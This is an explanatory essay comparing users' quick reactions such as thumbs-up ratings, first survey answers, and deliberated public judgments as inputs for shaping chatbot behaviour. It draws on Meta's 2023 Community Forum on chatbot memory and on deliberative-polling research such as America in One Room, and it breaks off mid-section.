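# Deliberated Judgments and Snap Reactions as Guides to How AI Should Behave

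## Reactions, survey answers and considered judgments

Companies that build AI chatbots decide how blunt the chatbots should be, which subjects they should avoid, and what they should remember about users. Many of these decisions depend on values rather than engineering, and some developers have asked the public for help. Developers can record how people react while using a chatbot, through ratings, clicks and whether they come back the next day. They can also bring a group of people together, give them information and time to talk, and ask at the end what they think. The two methods can give different results, and someone then has to decide which should shape the product.

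The decision matters because developers use human judgments to build the chatbot. A language model, the software underneath a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing. Developers then show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a preference model, which predicts the answer people would pick, and they adjust the chatbot to produce answers the preference model scores highly. The chatbot learns whatever the raters rewarded, including things they rewarded by mistake. Some developers also train on a constitution, a written list of principles, which can include judgments about general rules.

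### A chatbot that remembers without telling the user

In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, asked members of the public in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots that draw on a user's earlier conversations to improve their answers without telling the user. It did so at a Community Forum, an event it ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) lists three proposals that would let a chatbot use past conversations to offer the best user experience. One would allow this even if nobody informs the user, another would require that the user know, and the strictest would also require that users can see and delete their chat history. Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum informed its strategy on chatbot memory.

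Suppose a user mentions to a chatbot in March that her father has diabetes. In June she asks for a dessert recipe for a family dinner, and the chatbot uses the March conversation to suggest one with little sugar. She is pleased and presses the thumbs-up. Her click is a reactive signal, which is a quick response to a chatbot's output or behaviour. Choosing between two answers and continuing to use the chatbot are also reactive signals. The click records that this answer pleased her. If she does not know that the chatbot used the March conversation, her click cannot be a judgment about whether it should have done so without telling her. But if the developer trains on such clicks, hers will count in favour of whatever produced the recipe, including the use of the March conversation.

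Suppose a pollster then asks her whether chatbots should use past conversations even when nobody tells the user. Her reply is a first survey answer, meaning what a person says about a general question before receiving information or discussing it. This time she is judging the practice, though she may have formed her opinion in the few seconds after hearing the question.

A considered judgment is what she would say after getting balanced information, taking time to reflect and talking with others. At Meta's forum, participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small groups by video and put questions to panels of experts. When they answered the survey again, more of them in all four countries opposed the undisclosed use of past conversations than before. If our user had taken part, her final answer would have shown the organisers whether she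 still accepted the practice after hearing what others feared or liked about it, but not whether the recipe was any good.

### Five differences at once

The click and the forum verdict differ in at least five respects, only some of which a scale from thoughtless to thoughtful would capture.

| | Reactive signal | First survey answer | Considered judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | One answer, or the experience of using the chatbot | A general rule | A general rule |
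| Information | Whatever the user can see or already knows | Whatever the person already knows | Balanced briefing and replies from experts |
| Time | Often seconds | Seconds or minutes | Hours of discussion, often after weeks of notice |
| Exchange with others | Usually none | Usually none | Moderated discussion with people of differing views |
| Who responds | Users who react, or raters whom a developer recruits | People who agree to a survey | People who accept an invitation and attend |

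The first row alone can produce a wide gap. A diner can enjoy a dish and later vote to require restaurants to list allergens without having changed her mind. Similarly, our user can like the recipe and object to the hidden memory at the same moment and with the same knowledge.

A developer could collect a million thumbs-ups for answers that drew on past conversations without learning whether people accept this use of memory, because the users rating the answers weren't told about it. One sentence on the screen ("this answer uses your conversation of 12 March") might change the ratings without any deliberation.

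Time and discussion are harder to separate, since organisers tend to supply them together. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes deliberative polls, in which a group chosen to resemble the population answers the same private questionnaire before and after deliberating. What they call the treatment starts well before anyone meets, because people who know that they will soon discuss a subject, perhaps on television, begin to follow it in the news and talk about it with family and friends. They then receive a briefing booklet, meet in small groups, hear from experts and politicians, and keep talking in corridors and bars. Organisers assign the small groups at random, so participants hear a wider range of views than most people meet in ordinary life. An openDemocracy account of one such poll describes how organisers can separate some of these influences by giving a questionnaire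 at the initial interview, at the start of the weekend and at the end. The change from the first to the last reflects everything, including preparation, while the change over the weekend reflects only what happened there.

The methods also differ in who responds. Clicks come from people who use the chatbot and choose to react. For Meta's forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people, of whom 1,545, or just over 9 percent, took part. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education, but this cannot guarantee that people willing to give up a weekend think like those who are not. The forum did reach some people whom clicks miss, since only about 60 percent of its participants had used ChatGPT beforehand. The father in the example may never have used a chatbot, even though one has stored information about his illness.

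Suppose 80 percent of users rewarded answers that relied on hidden memory, while 30 percent of a forum approved of hidden memory. This difference alone would not show that deliberation had an effect. Approval in the forum might have been 30 percent before anyone read the briefing material, because its members were judging a rule and knew what the rule was. To isolate the effect of deliberation, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time. The researcher would have users rate the answer, tell the same users about the memory and ask again, then ask them about the general rule, and finally ask again after they had discussed it.

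Deliberative polls hold two of the five things steady. The same people answer the same question twice, so neither the object of judgment nor the make-up of the group can explain a change. But the polls compare considered answers with earlier survey answers, not with clicks such as a thumbs-up. This is easy to miss because advocates of deliberation use language that seems to cover both. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, an announcement of a 2025 forum on AI agents, contrasts considered feedback with "a knee-jerk reaction", a phrase that also fits a thumbs-up.

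### Unstable answers

People doubted quick answers long before chatbots existed. In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the replies and found that, on a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Converse looked for a pattern of change that could produce such figures. In the one that fitted best, some people held a fixed view and gave it every time, and the rest answered as if at random. This pattern fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less closely, which left room for a small number of people who had really changed their minds. Converse called the random replies non-attitudes,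 meaning opinions that people produced because an interviewer had asked for one.

Some critics blamed the questionnaire, arguing that even a firm opinion is hard to measure and that a clumsy question will make it look shaky. Luskin and colleagues think later evidence on how little people know about policy has largely settled the matter in Converse's favour. They have a stake in that conclusion, since one of them, Fishkin, devised the deliberative poll to remedy the problem. Converse's own partial answer was that people who had shown an unprompted interest in a subject answered the same questions much more consistently, which is hard to explain if the wording was at fault.

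Another reply accepts that individuals waver but denies that it matters much. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, defended collective opinion as meaningful even where individual answers are unstable. This kind of defence works if errors are random, because about as many people will then err in one direction as in the other, and the total will be about right. Luskin and colleagues reject the claim that public opinion as a whole would look the same if everyone were well informed. Errors do not cancel out in the case of hidden memory, where users who do not know that a chatbot is using their old conversations all lack the same fact, so adding up their ratings will not correct for it.

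Converse's finding applies most directly to first survey answers, especially on questions that few people have thought about, as chatbot memory surely was in 2023. It applies less to clicks. Converse found that survey answers were least stable on remote matters such as foreign aid and steadier on matters close to people's lives, and few things are closer than a chatbot reply one has just asked for. Our user might well press the thumbs-up again if the same recipe came back next month, in which case her reaction would be stable but still uninformed. The finding also matters for studies of deliberation. If people give different answers two years apart for no particular reason, some of those who change their answers over a weekend may be doing the same. Organisers therefore need a control group of comparable people who answer both questionnaires without deliberating.

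### Raw opinion and public judgment

Converse asked whether people had opinions at all, and the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich asked how good those opinions were. Yankelovich (1991) offered a theory of how opinion matures in *Coming to public judgment*, and he summarised it for *Fortune* magazine in *How Public Opinion Really Works* (1992). He placed opinions on a range from raw opinion to public judgment. Raw opinion may be vehement, but it changes easily because people have not thought through what their views would entail. Public judgment is stable and consistent, and the people who hold it accept the drawbacks of what they want. Two people can reach opposite public judgments on chatbot memory, provided that each accepts the drawbacks of their own position.

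He placed seven stages between the two ends. People become aware of an issue, feel that it is urgent and discover that there are choices. Then they stall in wishful thinking, wanting the benefits without the drawbacks. After that they weigh the choices seriously, take a stand intellectually and finally accept it morally and emotionally. He illustrated the failure to tell these stages apart with a 1988 law that capped what older Americans would pay for catastrophic hospital care. Polls had found that 69 percent of older Americans supported such a programme, and legislators took this to mean that they would also accept the higher premiums. They did not, and Congress repealed the law a year and a half later.

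*Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice* (2004), a published talk, gives a starker case. Some 17 polls on President Clinton's health plan had found average support of 71 percent. When Yankelovich's team pressed people on how firmly they held this view, and they began to see costs and inconveniences, support fell to 34 percent. By his account, this took only some pointed questions, without a forum or a weekend of discussion. A thumbs-up for hidden memory resembles the 71 percent in one respect: the user has enjoyed the benefit and nobody has yet mentioned the drawbacks. Support might not fall as far, since some people may think the drawbacks small when they learn of them.

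### What people would think

Fishkin developed the deliberative poll as an alternative to polls of raw opinion. Fishkin (2018) complains that ordinary pollsters ask people to react to sound bites and headlines. They record public opinion, however little thought went into it. Luskin and colleagues explain that a deliberative poll should reveal the opinions people would hold after more serious thought and with better information. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* likewise describes the resulting changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and more engaged.

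Any claim about what the public would conclude is an inference, because nobody outside the room has been through the process. It describes a public that does not exist, which Luskin and colleagues call a "hypothetical public". The inference holds only to the extent that the participants resemble everyone else and the conditions in the room are good. Participants given a one-sided briefing booklet would still reach a considered judgment, in the sense that they had considered it, but it would be a poor guide to what the wider public would conclude after a fair hearing.

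Yankelovich shared the general ambition and welcomed the movement for deliberation, but he had fundamental reservations about the method. He thought that people greatly exaggerate the role of information. He saw coming to a judgment as emotional work as much as reasoning, because it meant giving up something one values, and he expected the public to need at least ten years to do it on a complex issue. By that standard, a change of opinion over a weekend might be only an early stage in reaching a judgment. He did allow that organisers could shorten the process if they prepared the choices well, set out the pros and cons of each and made people confront their wishful thinking. Meta's organisers did present each proposal with pros and cons that posed trade-offs, but they had to cover 38 proposals in one weekend.

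## How a deliberative poll works and how far it moves opinion

A weekend of discussion is long enough to change many answers on a questionnaire, though it may be too short to finish the process Yankelovich described. One of the best documented deliberative polls, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

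### From the first questionnaire to the last

Organisers start by recruiting a sample. For America in One Room, the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago recruited from its standing survey panel, whose members it chooses at random rather than letting people sign up.

The recruits answer a questionnaire before they see any material. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that this stage resembles an ordinary opinion poll. The Dallas recruits rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

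Participants then receive a briefing that an advisory committee, whose members disagree about the subject, has checked for balance and accuracy. The Dallas booklet set out the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, and short videos covered the same material. Many of the proposals came from presidential candidates, but the organisers left out the names of candidates and parties so that participants would consider each proposal on its merits.

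Organisers assign participants to small groups at random. In Dallas, the groups averaged about 13 people and stayed together all weekend. A moderator tries to make sure that each group covers the arguments on both sides and invites members to add their own, without hinting at a personal view. More than 90 percent of the Dallas participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is reassuring, although people do not always notice when someone is steering them.

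Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold opposing views. In Dallas, 90-minute group discussions alternated with 90-minute sessions in which the experts answered questions. Groups could also send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers, who replied during the event.

Participants privately fill in the original questionnaire again just before they leave. The groups do not hold a show of hands or try to agree, so a participant who sided with the majority in conversation can still answer differently on paper. Citizens' assemblies work differently. British Columbia's had about 160 members, who met over successive weekends and arrived at a joint recommendation. The meta-analysis in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* links voting in minipublics to weaker reasoning by their members, which is some evidence in favour of avoiding votes.

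Organisers can run the same procedure online. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stanford platform that hosted Meta's forums. Software moderates video rooms of 5 to 12 people, who join a visible queue, speak for up to 45 seconds at a time, and vote on when to move to the next proposal.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Some of the change between the two questionnaires might have happened if participants had stayed at home. Researchers therefore subtract the change in the control group, which gives the net effect:

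**Net effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)**

America in One Room had a control group of 844 registered voters from the same NORC panel. One question asked people to rate how warmly they felt toward each party, with higher numbers meaning warmer feelings. Democrats who went to Dallas rated Republicans 19.49 on average before the event and 32.56 after it, a rise of 13.07. Among Democrats in the control group, the average went from 21.75 to 21.06, a fall of 0.69. Subtracting the control group's change from the attendees' change gives a net effect of 13.76. The same calculation for Republicans' feelings about Democrats gives 14.89.

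The formula assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, even if they started in different places. Suppose a newspaper reveals, between the two questionnaires, that a chatbot company has leaked its users' conversations. If participants and controls react in the same way, the subtraction removes the effect of the news. But if participants follow technology news more closely than controls do, they may become more worried about chatbot memory whether or not they deliberate, and the formula will wrongly attribute the extra worry to deliberation.

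Random assignment makes the assumption easier to defend, because it leaves to chance who deliberates and who only answers the questions. Goyal and colleagues say that organisers of polls on the Stanford platform divide people this way. But if many of the people assigned to deliberate don't attend, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

The control group also shows how opinions change when people only answer the same questions twice. In Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, Goyal and colleagues found that opinions in the control groups tended to converge, even though their members had not read the briefing or talked to one another. Among people who deliberated, opinions converged on some issues and diverged on others. Without a control group, a researcher could easily have attributed to discussion the convergence that came from being asked again.

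### What moved in Dallas and what did not

Opinion moved a long way on some proposals. Before the event, 79 percent of Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live and work permanently in the United States, and afterwards 40 percent did. Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child, which a Democratic presidential candidate had put at the centre of his campaign, fell from 62 to 21 percent. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23 to 62 percent.

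Percentages like these can make a shift look larger than it is, because a person who moves from 5 to 6 on the scale is then counted as a supporter. The average Republican rating of the trade agreement rose by less than two points out of ten. The average ratings below cover some of the proposals on which opinion moved most and some on which it hardly moved.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
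|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Commit to a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 5.4 |
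| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 → 6.5 | 4.6 → 4.6 |

All seven come from a set of 26 proposals that Fishkin and colleagues classed as extremely polarised. A proposal qualified if at least 15 percent of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans were at the other, and if most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme group. Across the 26, the median shift in average rating was about half a point for Democrats and one point for Republicans. These figures don't subtract changes in the control group, but Fishkin and colleagues report that it changed very little over the same period, so adjusting for it would make little difference.

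The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The change was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20 of them, counting the trade agreement, where both parties ended up in favour. Averaged across all 26 proposals, the distance between the parties' published ratings fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, leaving roughly three quarters of the original disagreement. The gap widened slightly on some proposals, including the Green New Deal and the taxation of capital gains. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the questionnaire's other 21 proposals, which had not met the test for extreme polarisation.

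The parties sometimes moved closer by shifting in the same direction. Members of both parties turned against the bond for newborns, and the gap shrank because Democratic support started higher and fell more. Participants raised concerns about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different living costs, and some expensive proposals lost Democratic support. On immigration, both parties became more sympathetic to refugees and undocumented immigrants. Democrats were already sympathetic, and most of the movement came from Republicans.

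People who started at 0 or 10 on a proposal also moved, and the two extremes drew closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, since a person at 10 can only stay there or come down, and some of the people Converse described as answering at random will have landed on 10 by chance. But the same is true of people in the control group who started at 0 or 10, and the narrowing was still significant on all 26 proposals after the researchers compared participants with the control group.

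### How typical these shifts are

The Dallas figures are close to the norm. In 21 deliberative polls, held in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria, 5,736 people discussed 139 policy issues. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average opinion on an issue moved by 0.092, while the average individual moved by 0.203. On the scale used in Dallas, these shifts would be about 0.9 and 2 points, respectively. Both figures are the full change between the two questionnaires, with no control group's change subtracted.

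The average moved less than half as far as individuals did because many of their changes cancelled out. If ten people go up two points and ten go down two, a poll that reports only the average will show no change. Some of the individual movement is probably also noise of the kind Converse found.

Goyal and colleagues measured the movement that averages hide with Kendall's rank correlation, which shows how far participants keep their original order when ranked by their ratings. It equals 1 if the order stays the same and falls as more pairs of people swap. Suppose Ana rates a proposal 3 and Ben rates it 7 before they deliberate, and afterwards Ana rates it 6 and Ben rates it 5. Their average has risen only from 5 to 5.5, but Ana now rates the proposal higher than Ben does. In Meta's 2022 forum, which covered 32 countries, the deliberators' order was less stable than the control group's on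 97 percent of the questions, and in the 2023 forum on 93 percent. Since the control group also answered twice, careless answering alone is unlikely to explain the difference. People seem to have reconsidered their views on many questions, including some where the average barely moved.

The Danish poll of 2000 on joining the euro shows another way a change in the totals can mislead. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports that support rose from 45 to 56 percent and opposition from 37 to 43 percent. Both sides gained because the share of people on neither side fell from 18 percent to 1. Support grew by eleven points, but its lead over opposition grew by only five. At least 20 percent of participants changed their minds more than once during the event, which comparing only the first and last questionnaires would have missed.

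*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) studied the direction in which attitudes changed across a small sample of deliberative polls. Participants tended to move toward more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values, and the strongest shifts came on factual statements rather than on statements about what should be done. The study left out items on which attitudes had not changed, so it cannot show how often deliberation leaves opinions unchanged.

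A consistent shift in opinion could have two explanations. People who learn more about public policy may tend to become more cosmopolitan, or the briefings and experts may lean that way despite the committees that check them. The Dallas results don't fit either explanation neatly, because opinions there did not all move in one political direction. Participants moved left on immigration and foreign policy but right on the economy as a whole, and Republicans became less enthusiastic about cutting corporate tax.

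Other kinds of minipublic support the general picture. In Finland, researchers ran two experimental minipublics, with 135 and 207 participants, and compared people's actual changes of opinion with their own accounts of whether they had changed their minds. Most participants had little idea whether their opinions had changed. They were most likely to notice a change when they had switched sides on an issue, and they did not recognise, or would not admit, that they had moved toward a more extreme position. Researchers should therefore measure change with two questionnaires rather than ask participants at the end of a weekend whether it changed their minds.

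### Ten months later

NORC contacted the Dallas participants and the control group again in July 2020. To compare the results over time, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. They did the same for each policy area, with these average scores for participants:

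| Policy area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Most of the large shifts had faded. On immigration, where participants had moved furthest, less than a third of the change was left. Nearly all of the shift on health care remained, but it had been small. When the researchers compared participants with the control group over the full ten months, the lasting effects on policy views "appear to wash out". Feelings about the other party had also moved back toward where they started.

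The researchers do not think this fading undermines a deliberative poll as a form of consultation. The poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and decision-makers can treat the result as a recommendation at that point. Participants then go home to their usual friends and news sources, in this case during a bitter election campaign, so some of the effect would be likely to wear off.

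This is a reasonable defence of using the result, but it is hard to reconcile with Yankelovich's idea that public judgment is stable. If most participants moved back towards their earlier views within a year, then either they had not reached public judgment or the campaign moved them away from it. We can't tell which from the survey. Someone who acts on a forum's verdict should expect that many of its members may no longer hold it a year later.

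The changes may fade less completely on other subjects. The 26 proposals were among the most partisan in American politics, and the campaign constantly reminded participants which side they were supposed to be on. In a later American deliberative poll on democratic reform, Republican support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30 to 48 percent during the event and was 38 percent three months later. A little under half of the increase remained, though over a much shorter period. Views on how a chatbot should behave are less tied to party loyalty, so considered judgments might last longer, though people might also forget a subject they seldom discuss.

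Behaviour at the 2020 election is harder to interpret. Shortly before it, 59.5 percent of the Dallas participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Because this compares the groups at a single moment instead of measuring how each had changed, it is not a net effect, and the participants might have leaned further toward Biden all along.

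Fishkin and colleagues tried to rule this out. They used the control group to build a statistical model that predicted people's votes from their 2019 answers, including their opinions of both men, and then applied it to the participants. It predicted most participants' votes well, but those with scores between 3 and 5, just left of centre, favoured Biden more than it predicted. The researchers think the weekend made participants more interested in politics, since they followed the campaign more closely and knew more about who controlled Congress. This is plausible, but the researchers could trace only a small part of the gap to a specific cause. The shift to the left over the weekend accounted for an increase of about 2 percent in the probability of voting for Biden, or about 6 percent among people near the middle.

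### Who accepts the invitation

People who are willing to spend a weekend talking about politics might know more than others or be more willing to change their minds. Few of the people invited to Meta's 2023 forum took part, which makes this concern hard to dismiss.

In Dallas, at least, the volunteers resembled the control group before the event. The two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven political knowledge questions, and they gave almost identical answers when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly. The volunteers were not especially friendly to the other party either. Republicans who went to Dallas initially rated Democrats about 20, compared with 19 among Republicans in the control group, and Democrats who went were slightly colder toward Republicans than Democrats in the control group were.

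Of the 526 participants, 523 completed the weekend and 491 answered the survey ten months later, so the results are not due to people leaving because discussion annoyed or bored them. Uneven dropout between participants and controls does not explain the results either, because the differences between the two groups in age, education, party and other characteristics stayed about the same across the later surveys.

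Everyone in the control group had also agreed to join a survey panel and answer long questionnaires, so these comparisons show that the participants resembled other people who take surveys, but provide little information about people who refuse to. By design, the sample included only registered voters, which excluded undocumented immigrants, although some participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought their experiences into the discussion.

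Weighting can help if volunteers start with different opinions because of their age or education, and the net-effect formula subtracts any constant difference between the groups. Neither method helps if volunteers respond differently to deliberation itself. *When do deliberative citizens change their opinions?*, a study of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, examines whether people react differently depending on how much they already know. In the American follow-up, the largest lasting gains in political engagement came among people who started with the least political knowledge. If this holds elsewhere, results from a forum of well-informed volunteers could understate how deliberation would affect the rest of the public.

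A deliberative poll could overstate how far deliberation moves opinion if the people who stay away are the most stubborn. Researchers can find out only by getting reluctant people to attend, which is partly why organisers pay participants. The money may attract people who don't want to spend a weekend discussing policy.

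## Which parts of deliberation change people's minds

Between the two questionnaires of a deliberative poll, participants have time to think, receive information and talk with people who disagree with them. Seeing the same questions twice can also affect their answers by itself. These four influences differ greatly in cost. A chatbot company could ask its users a question again a week later for almost nothing and show them a short briefing for little more, but a weekend of moderated discussion requires recruiting and paying hundreds of people. If the briefing causes most of the change in participants' views, the company might not need the weekend.

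### Being asked again

Opinions in the control groups of Meta's forums tended to converge. Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance, which grows as people's ratings spread from the average. The variance in the control groups fell on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 43 of 44 in 2023, typically by 6 or 7 percent.

The random wavering Converse described would not produce this fall. If some people choose 10 by chance the first time, about as many should do so the second time, and the spread of ratings should stay the same. Perhaps the first questionnaire prompted people to think, or they were less engaged the second time and chose ratings nearer the middle.

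Answering twice did less to help people form an opinion in the first place. In 2023 the share of "no opinion" replies barely changed in the control group, from 8.3 to 8.2 percent, but fell from 9.2 to 5.9 percent among the people who deliberated.

### Thinking without new information

Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of reflection by hurrying some people and making others wait. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) put people into groups of four, gave each person a small sum and let them keep it or pay some into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so the group earned the most if everyone paid in, but each person earned the most by paying nothing. People who had to decide within 10 seconds paid in more than people who had to wait at least that long. The researchers took this as evidence that our first impulse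 is to cooperate and that reflection makes us more selfish.

Many people missed the time limit, however, and the researchers left them out. This can skew the results, because slow deciders may, for example, be less generous or more confused about the rules than fast ones. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 21 laboratories that repeated the experiment, in which about 66 percent of the hurried participants were too slow. With those people excluded, the hurried group paid in about 10 percentage points more than the group that waited, but the difference disappeared when everyone was included.

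Studies of moral dilemmas have also produced conflicting results. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and Moral Judgment*, found that hurried people were less willing to accept killing one person to save several, at least in the dilemmas where the killing was most disturbing. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) then gave four such dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task changed their judgments or how much they gave to charity.

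These experiments test the effect of a little more time when people have nothing new to think about. They give little reason to expect that making users wait ten seconds before pressing a thumbs-up would change many ratings. Several weeks of reflection on arguments from both sides could still matter a good deal.

### Information and talk

Because millions of people cannot all talk to one another, Goodin (2003) proposed that they could get some of the benefits of deliberation by imagining themselves in other people's positions. He calls this "democratic deliberation within".

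In *When Does Deliberation Begin* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer studied when members of a citizens' jury changed their minds. The jury, a small group of citizens who heard evidence before reaching a view, considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. The jurors first received information and then held formal discussions. Their attitudes changed more during the information phase, which Goodin and Niemeyer thought involved a large amount of private reflection.

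The order of the phases makes this result hard to interpret. Jurors who had already heard the main arguments had less to learn from one another, so discussion might have changed more minds if it had come first. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of the reflection it prompted.

*Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a blog post, draws a stronger conclusion from the case, that jurors should be given balanced evidence and discouraged from talking at all. The argument goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority of a large jury will almost certainly be right. If one persuasive juror misleads the rest, their mistakes are no longer independent and don't cancel out.

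Condorcet's reasoning applies best to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a defendant was at the scene. No fact settles whether a chatbot may use old conversations without telling the user. Someone deciding that question might need to hear from a person whose illness a relative has mentioned to a chatbot, and a briefing booklet may leave out that perspective.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that avoided the problem of order. It was part of a deliberative poll that brought together 133 people from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, for a weekend in March 2002. They discussed how much service the local airport should offer and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. The organisers randomly assigned half of the 16 small groups to start with the airport and the other half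 to start with the tax. Everyone answered the questionnaire at recruitment, after the first session and at the end.

The table shows how far opinion moved from letting each town keep its revenue toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Groups | Recruitment to end of first session | End of first session to end of weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax sharing first | +0.313 | +0.090 |
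| Discussed the airport first | −0.012 | +0.318 |

By the end of the first session, everyone had received a briefing booklet on both subjects and had time to discuss them at home. Yet the people who started with the airport had not shifted their views on tax sharing, and they had learned little about it from the booklet. Their share of correct answers to a few factual questions about tax sharing had risen by about 6 percentage points, compared with 40 points in the groups that had just discussed it. Once they discussed tax sharing themselves, their views shifted by about as much as the others' had.

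Opinion on the airport moved less, and it is less clear what moved it. Support for expansion over closure fell by 0.168 in the groups that discussed it first and by 0.085 in the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Neither set of groups moved much afterwards. Farrar and colleagues suspect that most of the change happened before the weekend, as people read the briefing and talked with family and friends. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and only seven mentioning tax sharing, so many people had probably heard the airport arguments already. If familiarity explains the difference, a forum will move opinion most on subjects that people have barely discussed. Chatbot memory was probably one of these subjects in 2023, though that may change.

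The New Haven sessions also changed how people ranked the options. If a forum must choose between lax, moderate and strict rules for chatbot memory, a voter whose favourite is lax should normally prefer moderate to strict. If many voters rank the options without any such order, one majority can prefer lax to moderate, another moderate to strict, and a third strict to lax, leaving no clear winner. On tax sharing, the share of participants whose rankings fitted a single order rose from 52 to 80 percent. During the first session, it rose by 21 percentage points in the groups discussing that subject and by 7 in the others.

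In the New Haven experiment, attending a session changed minds more than receiving a booklet did, at least on tax sharing. But every session included both small-group discussion and questions to a panel of experts, so the experiment doesn't show whether neighbours or experts persuaded people. Goodin and Niemeyer could still be right that information matters most, if people absorb it better from a live expert than from paper.

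### How opinions change places

Kendall's rank correlation, the measure of reshuffling from the last section, is easy to calculate for a small group. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a forum.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 8 |
| Ella | 9 | 7 |

The average is 5.4 both times. To calculate the correlation, take every possible pair of people, of which there are ten, and check whether the one who gave the higher rating before still does so afterwards. Ana started below Ben and Chloe and finished above them, and Dev overtook Ella. That makes three pairs that swapped and seven that did not. Subtract the swaps from the rest and divide by the number of pairs:

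**(7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4**

If all five had raised their ratings by one point, or had all moved halfway toward the average, no pair would have swapped order and the result would have been 1. Goyal and colleagues argue that the measure therefore helps tell reconsideration from conformity, since responding to the arguments may change people's order while drifting toward the group's average does not.

In both of Meta's forums, people who deliberated changed rank relative to one another more than the control group did on nearly every question, but the difference on a typical question was small. In 2023, the median correlation between first and second answers was 0.385 in the control group and 0.327 among deliberators. That means about 31 of every 100 pairs of people swapped order in the control group, which only answered twice, and about 34 did among deliberators. The 2022 figures were about 35 and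 38, so in both years most of the reordering would have happened without a forum.

Tired participants could also produce extra swaps by filling in the last questionnaire carelessly. The 2023 ratings are some evidence against this, because careless answers would tend to scatter, whereas these moved closer together. Disagreement fell by more than 10 percent on 20 of the 44 questions among deliberators, but on only 6 in the control group. The 2022 results were more mixed, with disagreement growing on 39 percent of questions among deliberators and 3 percent among controls. In both years, people with unusually high or low ratings moved toward the middle slightly more if they had deliberated.

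Reshuffling shows that people changed their minds individually, but not that they did so for good reasons, since a participant who comes to believe a false claim will also change position.

### Reasons, anecdotes and new points

Goyal and colleagues studied which features of a discussion are associated with changes of opinion, using transcripts from Shaping Our Future, a 2021 event at 38 American colleges and universities. The 617 participants, split into 116 groups, discussed eight proposals on subjects such as a wealth tax and the election of the president. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify 6,232 statements as opposing, neutral toward or supporting the proposal, and GPT-4 to rate how well the speaker justified each point and how new it was.

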